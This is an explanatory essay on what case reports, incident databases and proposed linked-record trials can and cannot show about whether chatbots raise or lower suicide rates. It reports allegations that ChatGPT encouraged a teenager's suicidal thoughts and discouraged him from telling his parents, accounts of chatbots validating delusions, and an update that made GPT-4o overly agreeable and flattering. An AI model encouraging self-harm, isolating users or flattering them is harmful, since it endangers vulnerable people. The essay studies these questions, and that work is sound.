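Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from news stories, lawsuits and bereaved relatives, because trials and surveys of chatbot users have shown almost nothing about them. A single case can reveal how a chatbot might contribute to a suicide, but even many cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

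### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they didn't know she was suicidal, and neither did her best friend or her therapist. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that months after her death, the friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had used as a therapist named Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, but the family chose not to sue.

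The log shows that Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she hid from everyone else, but not what she would have done without it. Many people hid suicidal intentions long before chatbots existed, so Rottenberg might have told nobody anyway. Or the relief of telling ChatGPT might have made it easier not to tell her therapist. Researchers could test the second possibility in other people by randomly assigning access to a chatbot and measuring how often participants confide in another person.

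Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company answered that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also quotes the company's claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

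These facts would not show whether ChatGPT caused Raine's death, even if both sides agreed on them. A hundred referrals suggest that ChatGPT often recognised the danger, but the same log could also contain replies that made things worse. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT. But most people with such thoughts survive, and a bad reply may affect people with such thoughts the most. Proof that ChatGPT encouraged him would make it much more plausible that it contributed to his death, but he might still have died without it.

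The courts may not answer the causal question either. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 lawsuits in the coordinated proceeding that includes the Raine case. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Many suits against chatbot companies end in settlements, which leave the facts untested. Eight US states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly claiming that the company called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A court could accept that claim without deciding whether ChatGPT changes the suicide rate.

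### What a single case can establish

One chat log is enough to prove that a safeguard failed, for example if it shows that a chatbot gave a suicidal person information that its developer meant it to withhold. This doesn't require a comparison group, but one log can't show how often such failures happen. A case can also show that a mechanism is possible and worth testing, as Rottenberg's does for the idea that chatbots replace conversations with people.

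Establishing that the chatbot caused the death is much harder. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that blaming chatbots assumes we understand suicide far better than we do, since even psychiatrists often fail to foresee a patient's death. This is a good reason to doubt confident claims about any one person, but not to think that chatbots have no effect, because a cause can be real even if nobody can predict whom it will kill. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer even though doctors cannot predict which smokers will get it.

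Knowing the effect on the whole population would help with individual cases. If chatbot use multiplied the suicide rate by RR and never prevented a suicide, the share of users' suicides that it caused would be

share caused = (RR − 1) / RR

If the rate doubled, the share would be one half. US courts have sometimes used a doubling of risk as a benchmark in cases about drugs and chemicals, because plaintiffs usually have to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. Nobody has a reliable estimate of RR for chatbots.

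The formula gives too low an answer if the chatbot also prevents suicides. In the opening example, 139 people died instead of 144, so RR was below 1, but the chatbot caused ten of the 139 deaths, or 7%. Someone who read all 139 logs might be able to identify some of those ten, which is impossible from the death counts alone.

### Collections of cases

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a psychiatric crisis linked in time to chatbot use. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide. Several articles could describe the same death, so the number of people who died may be lower than 35.

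The articles contain little of what an investigator would need to judge causation. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 71 articles, and police or medical records in one. Only four articles acknowledged another possible explanation for what happened. The cases also reached journalists in an unusual way, since 42 of the 45 articles with information about legal action mentioned a lawsuit. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 reported a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. This difference probably reflects which stories about teenagers become news, not how often teenagers in crisis die.

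Researchers can collect more varied cases by asking people directly. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group. Users submitted 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusional beliefs, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated them. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a suicide.

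All four suicides were necessarily reported second-hand. Second-hand accounts mentioned social isolation more often than users' own accounts did, by 54 percentage points. Relatives may notice isolation that users do not, or they may mostly report the worst cases. Morrin and colleagues do not treat the accounts as evidence of how common such harms are or what caused them. The form was for people who thought a chatbot had done harm, so it could not measure how many people chatbots had helped.

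### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

To know whether the reported deaths are surprisingly many, we need to know how many there would be if chatbots had no effect. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users who die by suicide at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year, or nearly 1,400 a week

If a typical user opened ChatGPT on three days out of seven, about 600 of those 1,400 would have used it on the day they died. If one in five of the 1,400 had mentioned suicide to it, deaths like these would leave more than 14,000 chat logs mentioning suicide a year. The estimates of 600 and 14,000 rest on guesses, but they show why a conversation about suicide with a popular chatbot shortly before someone's death is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. The conversation would be stronger evidence if hardly anyone used chatbots.

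There could be 33 coordinated lawsuits whether ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 10%, so it is not reassuring that 33 is tiny compared with 72,000 deaths. A 10% change would mean about 140 more or fewer deaths each week. If the rate rose, most of the additional deaths might never become public.

The expected number is also uncertain. At the US suicide rate, about 2,200 of the same 800 million people would die by suicide each week, rather than 1,400. That difference of about 800 is several times the effect of a 10% change in risk. So subtracting 1,400 from a count of suicides among ChatGPT users would not reveal the effect, even if the count were exact.

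Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. He said that 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that about 10% of the world's population talks to ChatGPT, and concluded that 1,500 people a week talk to it and still kill themselves (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). His starting figure was slightly high. *'I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched'* (Roytburg, 2025) gives the WHO total alongside his remarks as about 720,000 suicides a year, or about 13,800 a week.

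Altman's 1,500 is an estimate of how many users would die by suicide if they did so at the same rate as everyone else. It is not a count from OpenAI's records or an estimate of deaths that ChatGPT caused. The similar figure of 1,400 is not independent confirmation, because both numbers come from the same method. Altman also said that these people had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT, which was a guess. He added, "We probably didn't save their lives." That is true of any group made up only of people who died, since anyone ChatGPT did save would not be among the 1,500.

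### Missing benefits and missing harms

Prevented deaths leave no case to report. Altman told Carlson that he hears all day about lives ChatGPT has saved, but nobody has checked whether those people would have died without it. Case reports can also make a chatbot's successes look like failures. If someone died by suicide after a chatbot had helped them through several crises over two years, investigators would have a long chat log that ended in their death.

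These gaps bias public reports towards harm, but many harms also go unreported. Nobody connected Rottenberg's death with ChatGPT until her friend looked at the laptop. Other families may not have the password or think to look, and the person may have deleted the conversations. The known cases therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on the chatbot's net effect.

### Incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a rising count can mean that people report more incidents, that they use AI more, or that each use has become more dangerous. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for each of two periods. If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, for example, they call the trend "mitigating".

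Researchers searched two incident databases for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When the researchers counted instances of harm instead of entries, the 2025 figure rose to between 10,014 and 110,025, because two entries described large groups. A database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had 77 matches for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers found only four individual instances of harm among them.

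Because the databases capture so few cases, Mengesha and colleagues made separate estimates from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%. They classify the trend as mitigating, but their model gives this only a 59% probability.

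The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high, because the failure rates come from test conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, since a constant bias cancels out. But the bias may change over time, because Williams and colleagues found that the failure rate on hard prompts can drop much faster than the rate of unsafe replies in real use. The framework distinguishes increased use from increased danger, but it still requires good data on both. It also counts bad replies rather than deaths, so a "mitigating" trend does not mean that fewer people died.

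Few laws require companies to provide better data. As of May 2026, only the European Union and California required companies to report AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027. California's law covers only the largest developers and catastrophic events, so it would not apply to a single suicide. Neither California's law nor the EU's rules require companies to publish the reports.

### What drug regulators do with case reports

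Drug regulators have long experience with incomplete reports. Doctors, patients and companies send them suspected side effects, and analysts look for a signal, meaning a possible risk that deserves further study. Since analysts often do not know how many people took a drug, they compare its reports with those for other drugs. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

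Here a is the number of reports of a particular event with the drug, and b is the number of other reports for the drug. For the comparison drugs, c and d are the same two counts. Under a common rule of thumb, analysts treat the event as a signal only if the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three reports of the event with the drug, among other conditions.

Comparing chatbots by the share of reports that involve a death can mislead. Among the articles that Chung and colleagues collected, eight of the ten about Character.AI, a companion chatbot popular with teenagers, reported a death, as did 31 of the 49 about ChatGPT with a known outcome. The ratio of these shares is about 1.3, which seems to make Character.AI look slightly worse. But all ten Character.AI articles were about minors. Among articles about minors, the figures are eight of ten for Character.AI and 11 of 11 for ChatGPT,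 and the ratio falls to 0.8. Neither ratio measures danger, since each depends on which stories journalists chose to cover. Reports to a regulator would have a similar problem if a famous lawsuit led more families to report deaths involving one chatbot.

Drug safety experts use checklists to judge whether a drug was responsible for the event in an individual report. They ask whether the event began after the patient took the drug, whether something else could explain it, whether it stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it returned when they took it again. The last two questions are often the most informative, but they are useless for a death. They could help with suicidal thoughts that fade when someone stops using a chatbot and return when they start again, but the pattern would have to repeat, because suicidal thoughts can change greatly within hours.

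Case reports work best for linking a drug to events that almost never happen without it. Doctors could connect thalidomide with severe limb defects from fairly few cases because such defects were otherwise very rare. Suicide has many other causes, so a moderate increase among chatbot users would be hard to detect from case reports, however many there were.

Parts of the drug reporting system could still work for chatbots. A standard form could record the product, the version, the date and how heavily the person used it, and a central office could remove duplicates. Companies know how many conversations each version has had, so they could calculate the number of reports per million conversations. Drug regulators often cannot calculate the equivalent rate for doses. Comparing versions of the same chatbot would also reduce the distortion from bad publicity about one brand, but not the distortion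 from changes in publicity over time.

The accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study contain a possible signal of this kind. Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too eager to agree with users and flatter them. But the support group started collecting accounts that August, so people may simply have reported recent events. ChatGPT was also gaining users throughout this period, which could have increased the number of cases. OpenAI could investigate whether the changes contributed by comparing crisis conversations among users who received each change at different times.

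### Psychological autopsies and chat logs

A psychological autopsy is a detailed reconstruction of someone's life and state of mind before a suicide. Researchers interview relatives, friends and others about the person's mental health, recent troubles, treatment and any talk of suicide, and they check records. The Institute of Medicine says the best time for interviews is two to six months after the death, when grief is less raw but people are still willing to talk. Interviewing more people gives a fuller picture. An adolescent's friends, for example, may know more than the parents about the adolescent's drug use.

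The method depends on what people noticed and how they remember it. In one experiment that the Institute of Medicine cites, people's descriptions of someone's distress varied with how the person had died. Relatives who have read about chatbot lawsuits might likewise remember the chatbot as more important than it was. Interviews also miss anything the person never told anyone, and fewer than half of people who die by suicide leave a note.

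Chat logs can fill some of these gaps because they contain the person's dated messages and every chatbot reply. Investigators can see whether suicidal thoughts came before or after heavy chatbot use, whether the person mentioned telling a friend, and how the chatbot responded. In Rottenberg's case, interviews alone would have revealed almost none of this.

A chat log may not show whether the person called a crisis line, and some of what they typed may have been fiction or a test of the chatbot. The chatbot's replies also influence what people write next. Investigators who know that a person died may read ordinary remarks as warnings, so some investigators should read the logs without knowing who died.

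That requires logs from people who did not die by suicide. Psychological autopsy studies often use a comparison group, usually people who died of natural causes, and the Institute of Medicine suggests that a comparison with people who died in similar accidents could make the findings more valid. If investigators found that a chatbot had discouraged 20% of the people who died by suicide from seeking help, they would need to know whether it had done the same to 2% or 20% of similar users. They would also have to select deaths regardless of whether anyone suspected a chatbot, which a controlled study could do by using death records.

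Chat logs could even distort the death records. The Institute of Medicine cites estimates that at least half of deaths recorded as "undetermined" are suicides. If coroners began using chat logs to judge intent, they would correctly identify more suicides among chatbot users but not among everyone else. The recorded suicide rate would then rise among users even if the actual rate did not.

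## Study designs that could count deaths among chatbot users

A company knows who used which version of its chatbot, and death registers record who died and from what cause. Combining these records could show whether a chatbot changes the number of suicides, which no collection of cases can show. As of early December 2026, no study that combines them appears to be under way, so the best guides are studies of health systems, social media, gas supplies and vaccines.

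### Randomised release of a safety feature

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adult ChatGPT users would soon be able to name a trusted contact. A company could test such a feature by offering it to a random half of eligible users and withholding it from the rest for a year. Researchers would then look up both groups in death registers and compare the numbers of suicides. The company, the agencies that run the registers and at least one ethics board would have to cooperate.

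Simon and colleagues did most of this with health records in their outreach trial. A computer randomly assigned patients before anyone asked for their consent. Staff explained the study only to patients who were offered a programme, and those patients could decline. The health systems already matched their members against state death records, so the researchers could count deaths without contacting anyone.

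Chatbot companies would have to link user accounts to death records. Hobbs, Burke and colleagues did this for Facebook in *Online social integration is associated with reduced mortality risk* (2016), matching profiles to California death records by name and date of birth. They kept only people whose name and birth date together were unique in the state, and dropped anyone with a 1 January birthday because that was Facebook's default. This left 12.7 million profiles.

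Their results suggest how many deaths such matching misses. The 4 million Facebook users whom the researchers also found in the state's voter records died at 88% of the rate of voters who were not on Facebook. But the death rate among all 12.7 million profiles seemed to be only 63% of the voters' rate. If the two groups of Facebook users were equally healthy, the matching missed roughly 30% of the deaths in the larger group. Chatbot accounts may be harder to match, since some contain little more than a nickname and an email address.

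The feature being tested could change how many deaths researchers miss. For example, if it asks for users' full names, researchers might find 66% of the deaths in the group that has it and 60% in the other. A feature with no effect would then seem to increase suicides by 10%. Researchers can prevent this by matching only on details that users gave before the random assignment. False matches can make an effect look smaller. If a tenth of the matched deaths are those of strangers with similar details, a 10% reduction in suicides will look like 9%.

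### A trial with a million high-risk users in each group

Suppose that a company runs this trial among 2 million users who have mentioned suicidal thoughts, and that without the feature 200 per 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year. That rate is a guess. It is close to the 230 per 100,000 that Hubers and colleagues estimated for people with suicidal thoughts outside psychiatry, and less than half the 439 per 100,000 that Fazel and Runeson (2020), in *Suicide*, reported for the year after self-harm.

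About 2,000 people in the group without the feature would die. By the earlier formula, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6% reduction, or about 170 fewer deaths. If researchers could link only 60% of the deaths, their chance of detecting the same reduction would fall to 58%. They could make up for the loss by running the trial for 20 months instead of 12.

The table shows the smallest reduction that a one-year trial with a million people in each group could detect with 80% power.

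| Participants | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Deaths without the feature | Detectable reduction, all deaths linked | Detectable reduction, 60% linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US users | 14.4 | 144 | 30% | 38% |
| Users flagged by a classifier that is right 21% of the time | 53 | 530 | 16% | 21% |
| Users with suicidal thoughts | 200 | 2,000 | 8.6% | 11% |
| People who harmed themselves in the past year | 439 | 4,390 | 5.9% | 7.6% |

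The second row shows results for the classifier from the earlier example, if the people it flags by mistake die at the ordinary US rate. These false alarms nearly double the smallest effect the trial can detect.

Many useful features would still have effects too small to detect in a year. If a feature prevented 5% of suicides among users with suicidal thoughts, the trial would need about three years with complete linkage and five years with 60% linkage. Recruitment could also be difficult. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that figure is worldwide and includes people in many countries without usable death registers.

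### Staggered release across regions or dates

A company could release a feature in different regions on different dates, choosing the order at random and keeping to it. Researchers would then compare suicide rates in regions that have the feature with rates in regions still waiting for it, adjusting for each region's usual rate. They could use published death counts, so nobody would have to link accounts to death records.

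Regional counts include deaths among people who never used the chatbot, which makes the feature's effect harder to detect. If 15% of suicides are among people who would receive the feature, and it prevents a tenth of those, total suicides fall by only 1.5%. Detecting that would require data on about 137,000 suicides, or nearly three years of the US total. The real number would be higher, because people in one region share an economy, health services and local news, so their risks rise and fall together.

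Random order matters because companies might otherwise release a feature first where regulators are most worried or where the product is most popular. Comparing regions on the same date removes the effect of nationwide events. Fazel and Runeson report that suicides rise slightly after a celebrity's suicide. Such a rise could hide the effect of a feature released everywhere that week, or be mistaken for it.

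Researchers have run suicide-prevention trials in whole communities. Fazel and Runeson describe one in Sri Lanka that tested safer household storage of pesticides and found no reduction in suicides. The result was useful because suicides had fallen in several countries after bans on the most dangerous pesticides, which might have made safer storage seem certain to work.

A company could also release a feature to some accounts before others and link the accounts to death records. Every user would eventually get the feature, and until then the design would have nearly the statistical power of an ordinary randomised trial.

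### Comparing people who died with people who did not

A case-control study starts with the deaths. Researchers would identify everyone in a region who died by suicide over a year or two, and match each of them with several living people of the same age and sex. They would then compare how the two groups had used chatbots over a set period, such as the month before each death.

A case-control study, which would compare people who died by suicide with living people, needs far fewer participants than a trial. With 1,000 suicides and 4,000 living people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of about 1.3 if a fifth of the living people had used a chatbot in the month studied. But they would need cooperation from coroners or death registers, the chatbot companies and probably the families. If families who suspect a chatbot are the most willing to share logs, chatbot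 use will seem more common among the dead than it was.

Confounding by need is a bigger problem. *Suicide and all-cause mortality following routine hospital management of self-harm* followed 31,725 people treated in hospital after self-harm. Patients referred to outpatient psychiatric care were 2.4 times as likely as the others to die by suicide within a year. The ratio was still 1.86 among patients who, judging by their records, were about equally likely to be referred. This is probably because doctors referred patients who worried them for reasons missing from the data, not because referral nearly doubles the risk of suicide. A similar ratio for chatbot users would therefore be weak evidence of harm.

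A fairer comparison would include only people who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and test whether those who died were more likely to have used a particular version than those who survived. Users choose whether to confide in a chatbot, but they often have little control over which version answers. Comparing the replies themselves is harder because they depend on what the person wrote.

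Researchers can't easily count deaths among chatbot users without the chatbot companies' help. *A Pilot Case-Control Study of the Social Media Activity* looked for the Facebook accounts of 48 Australians who had died in suicide clusters and 480 who had died by suicide outside them. It found accounts for only 3 of the 48 and 20 of the 480. Private chatbot conversations would be even harder to find.

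### Comparing periods in the same person's life

Self-controlled studies avoid comparing different people. Researchers take people who had the event and ask whether it happened more often during exposed periods, such as weeks of chatbot use, than during the same people's other periods:

relative incidence = event rate in exposed periods / event rate in other periods

Sex, genes, childhood and anything else that stays constant cannot distort this ratio. The design works well for events that people survive. Fazel and Runeson cite studies of this type in which suicidal acts, including suicides, were 14% less common while people with bipolar disorder took lithium.

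Death makes it hard to compare the periods before and after people start using a chatbot, because anyone who dies first never starts. Suppose 200 people die by suicide at an even pace over a year, and all of them would have started using a chatbot on 1 July if still alive. The 100 who die before July never become users. If researchers study only users, they see 100 deaths after people started using the chatbot and none before, so the chatbot looks deadly even if it had no effect.

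Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues (2022), in *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures*, developed a method for studying COVID-19 vaccines when the event being studied affects whether a person is vaccinated afterward. The method disregards any exposure after the event and reweights the remaining data to represent what would happen if no exposure could follow the event. It also counts each person's observation period up to the planned end of the study, even if they died earlier. *COVID-19 vaccination and short-term mortality risk*, a 2026 study of the Dutch population, applied this method to deaths.

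The method requires a risk period whose length is known from the start, such as the two weeks after a vaccine dose. Chatbot use has no set length, since someone may use a chatbot every day for a year or stop after an evening. Researchers could study a fixed period after a particular event, such as a first conversation about suicide, but they would miss harm that built up over months.

Researchers could also study changes a company makes to its chatbot. *Death following partner bereavement* could use the standard method because records show when a person's partner died, even if the person died first. Similarly, a company knows when it switched each region to a new version, so the switch date is known even for users who died before it. If the dates differ between regions, researchers can separate the effect of the switch from that of the season.

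None of these methods corrects for changes in a person's state of mind. Nafilyan, Bermingham and colleagues studied 3,807 deaths among people aged 12 to 29 in England (*Risk of death following COVID-19 vaccination or positive SARS-CoV-2 test*, 2023). In the first week after vaccination, the death rate was less than half the rate in the comparison period. The vaccine could hardly have prevented so many deaths so quickly. The researchers think people postponed vaccination when ill, so recently vaccinated people were unusually healthy. Chatbot users would probably show the opposite pattern, since people may turn to a chatbot in their worst weeks.

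In the English study, linked national records helped investigate rare deadly side effects that the randomised vaccine trials were too small to detect. The records showed no overall increase in deaths in the 12 weeks after vaccination, but cardiac deaths among young women were 3.5 times as common after a first dose of a non-mRNA vaccine. That was about one extra death per 16,000 women vaccinated, though many of those who received these vaccines were already in poor health. Coroners' investigations delayed the registration of some deaths, so a chatbot study that counted suicides too soon would miss many of them.

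### Bans, outages and withdrawn models

Sometimes a government bans a chatbot, a service fails for a day or a company withdraws a model. If the timing is unrelated to users' mental health, researchers can compare suicides before and after the change, and in affected and unaffected places. They may need only death counts by date and place, though usage records from the company would show who lost access.

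The best-known natural experiment in suicide research is the removal of carbon monoxide from British household gas. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell. Total suicides fell by a third in England and Wales over about eight years. Figures in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) show that similar changes in other countries had different results.

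| Country | Share of suicides by gas at the start | Change in the total suicide rate |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 43% | −33% |
| Scotland | 46% | −10% |
| Netherlands | 21% | +31% |
| West Germany | 12% | +12% |
| Belgium | 4% | +34% |

Suicides by gas fell by more than 80% in all five places. Lim and colleagues attribute increases in other kinds of suicide mainly to existing trends, so the change may have saved lives even where the total rose. But Britain was the only place where gas accounted for enough suicides that the total could fall by a third. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a 2025 overview, reports that suicides by other means rose in eight of the 13 countries with usable data.

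Death records showed which suicides involved gas, so researchers could check whether the deaths that disappeared were the ones the new gas should prevent. Researchers could judge a chatbot ban only by the total number of suicides, because death records don't show who had been talking to a chatbot, unless they linked users' accounts to those records.

Researchers could learn almost nothing about chatbots' effect on suicides from a short outage. About 134 people die by suicide in the United States on an average day. If a third of them used a chatbot, and losing access changed their risk by 10%, the day's total would change by four or five deaths, but it typically varies by about 12 through chance alone. Researchers would need around 50 full-day outages to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

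Longer bans would give researchers more deaths to count, but people could switch to another chatbot or get around the ban. Sudden withdrawal is also different from never having had a chatbot, because someone who relied on a companion chatbot every night might be in more danger after losing it than before they first used it. A rise in suicides after a model was withdrawn would therefore not show that the model had been preventing suicides, though it would be a good reason to withdraw the next one more gradually.

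### National suicide trends

The weakest design compares a country's suicide rate with the growth of chatbot use. Commentators will probably use this design most, because the data are public and it requires nobody's cooperation. But it has no comparison group, so anything else that changes over the same years can produce or hide a trend.

Comparing two trends over time can be misleading. Kreitman and Platt point out in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose. Those trends alone could suggest that unemployment prevents suicide. But when Kreitman and Platt excluded suicides by gas, unemployment and suicide rose and fell closely together between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88.

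If a third of the people who would otherwise die by suicide used chatbots, and chatbots prevented a tenth of those deaths, the national rate would fall by about 3%. The age-adjusted US rate fell by about that much between 2023 and 2024, but many things besides chatbots could explain it. Rates also changed long before chatbots existed. According to Fazel and Runeson, the worldwide rate fell by an estimated 18% between 2000 and 2016, while the US rate rose by about 1.5% a year. National trends could reveal a very large, sudden effect, but they cannot rule out that chatbots cause or prevent a thousand US deaths a year.

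### Withholding a safeguard

Withholding a safety feature from suicidal people for the sake of a trial would sometimes be wrong. If a chatbot gives suicidal users dangerous information, the company should fix that for everyone at once. But a trial can be justified when nobody knows whether a feature helps. In the outreach trial, the skills training drew on an effective treatment, yet patients offered it harmed themselves more often than those in usual care.

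US rules let researchers waive consent only if a study poses minimal risk, so Simon and colleagues had to persuade ethics boards that a trial among suicidal patients could qualify. They distinguished the danger patients were already in from any danger the study added. Patients in the usual-care group received the care they would have had without the study, and the others were free to refuse the programmes. A chatbot company could make the same argument about testing a new feature, but it would be less convincing if the company had been about to release the feature to everyone, because the study would then withhold it from some users.

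Researchers could give both groups extra protection, such as regular risk checks. *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, guidance from the US National Institute of Mental Health, warns that better care in the comparison group means a trial needs more participants. If the extra checks halved suicides in both groups, the trial would need twice as many people to detect the same percentage reduction. It would also no longer show how the feature works for users who don't get the checks.

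A trial also needs rules for stopping early. In the trial by Simon and colleagues, statisticians compared the groups three times a year for signs of harm. The researchers did not investigate each suicide attempt as a possible side effect, because they expected hundreds and no single case could show that a programme was responsible. They did not plan to stop early for a benefit, because stopping would only have returned patients to usual care. A chatbot trial should check for benefit as well, because a company could give a successful feature to everyone the next day.

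### Privacy

Linking conversations about suicide to death records would create extremely sensitive data, but most of these designs do not require anyone to read a conversation. The company could give a separate organisation each user's name, date of birth and a random code. That organisation would search death records for the users and send researchers only the codes, dates and causes of death of those who had died. The company would tell the researchers which study group each code belonged to. The researchers would not see names or messages, and the company would not learn who had died.

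Much of this has been done before. Hobbs and colleagues analysed data without names after automatic matching, and needed approval from their university, two California state bodies and Facebook's own reviewers. The university waived informed consent because the data already existed. *Prediction of Mortality Using On-Line, Self-Reported Health Data* matched 188,698 users of an online health survey to California death records with similar approvals. NIMH notes that the details needed to obtain death records, the cost and the delay all vary from place to place, so a national study would need more than one agreement.

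Case-control studies are more intrusive if researchers read the logs. Families may also distrust a company they could end up suing. In a commentary published by UC Riverside (2025), scientists point out that OpenAI asked for a list of people invited to a teenager's memorial while defending itself over his death.

If a chatbot asked for legal names to improve matching with death records, users who value anonymity might stop mentioning suicide or switch to another product. It may be better to accept 60% linkage and run a longer trial than to change how participants behave.

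### Independence and access to data

A company that runs its own trial has an interest in the result. It could choose a favourable measure after seeing the data, or never publish. Researchers can limit these risks by registering their analysis in advance, having an outside body keep the list of who was assigned to which group, and securing the right to publish whatever they find. Working with a company is sometimes unavoidable. The Facebook study had one author who worked for Facebook and another who had been an intern there, but only the company could provide the data.

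OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent projects and drew more than 1,000 applications. The scientists in the UC Riverside commentary agree that better research is urgent, but they criticise such grants and object that the company's expert advisers work in private. Grants also don't remove the main obstacle to counting deaths, because even a well-funded independent team could not run any of the linked designs unless a company shared its records.

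Companies have given researchers some access to usage data, as in the study that linked 4,076 survey responses to ChatGPT accounts. No company appears to have publicly granted or refused access for a study of deaths. In March 2026, AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal met at a workshop in OpenAI's New York offices. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers, but that no such shared arrangement existed yet. Legal worries and competition also limit what companies share. A trusted third party would be even more useful if it could link the conversations to hospital and death records.

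### Using deaths to validate cheaper measures

Even a willing company could not count deaths for every change to its chatbot. But if it ran a few dozen randomised releases with linked records, researchers could find out which cheaper measures predict deaths. For each release, they would estimate the effect on a surrogate, such as the share of users who report suicidal thoughts, and use it to predict the effect on suicides. They would then compare the predictions with the actual effects:

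actual effect = α + β × predicted effect

Both effects are logarithms of hazard ratios. If the surrogate works well, α is close to 0, β is close to 1 and the results lie close to the line. A β near 0 means the surrogate is no help. If α is above 0, features tend to increase suicides even when the surrogate does not change, so the surrogate paradox could arise.

A study might cover 20 releases, each with about 4,000 linked deaths and a true effect on suicides that is typically about 5% in either direction. With a perfect surrogate, the 95% confidence interval for β would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.3, which is precise enough to be useful. But without a correction for chance, the trial-level association would appear to be only about 0.7, or about 0.6 if researchers could link only 60% of deaths.

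Hospital records would help because they include non-fatal self-harm, which was 12 times as common as death in the outreach trial. With 12 times as many events, a surrogate that perfectly predicted effects on self-harm would show an association of about 0.97. Researchers could first test whether a surrogate predicts self-harm, and then use the deaths to test whether effects on self-harm predict effects on suicides. As in the outreach trial, they would need to count severe injuries separately, because a feature could increase recorded self-harm just by making people more willing to seek care.

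Linking users to death records would also let researchers check directly for the surrogate paradox. Among users who gave the same answer about suicidal thoughts, researchers could compare the suicide rates of those who had each chatbot feature and those who didn't.

The next test of the surrogate should be whether it predicts the results of new releases before anyone counts the deaths. Because a surrogate may stop working after a major change to the chatbot, the company would still need occasional trials that count deaths. If the company randomised several features independently, the same 2 million people could take part in several of these trials at once.
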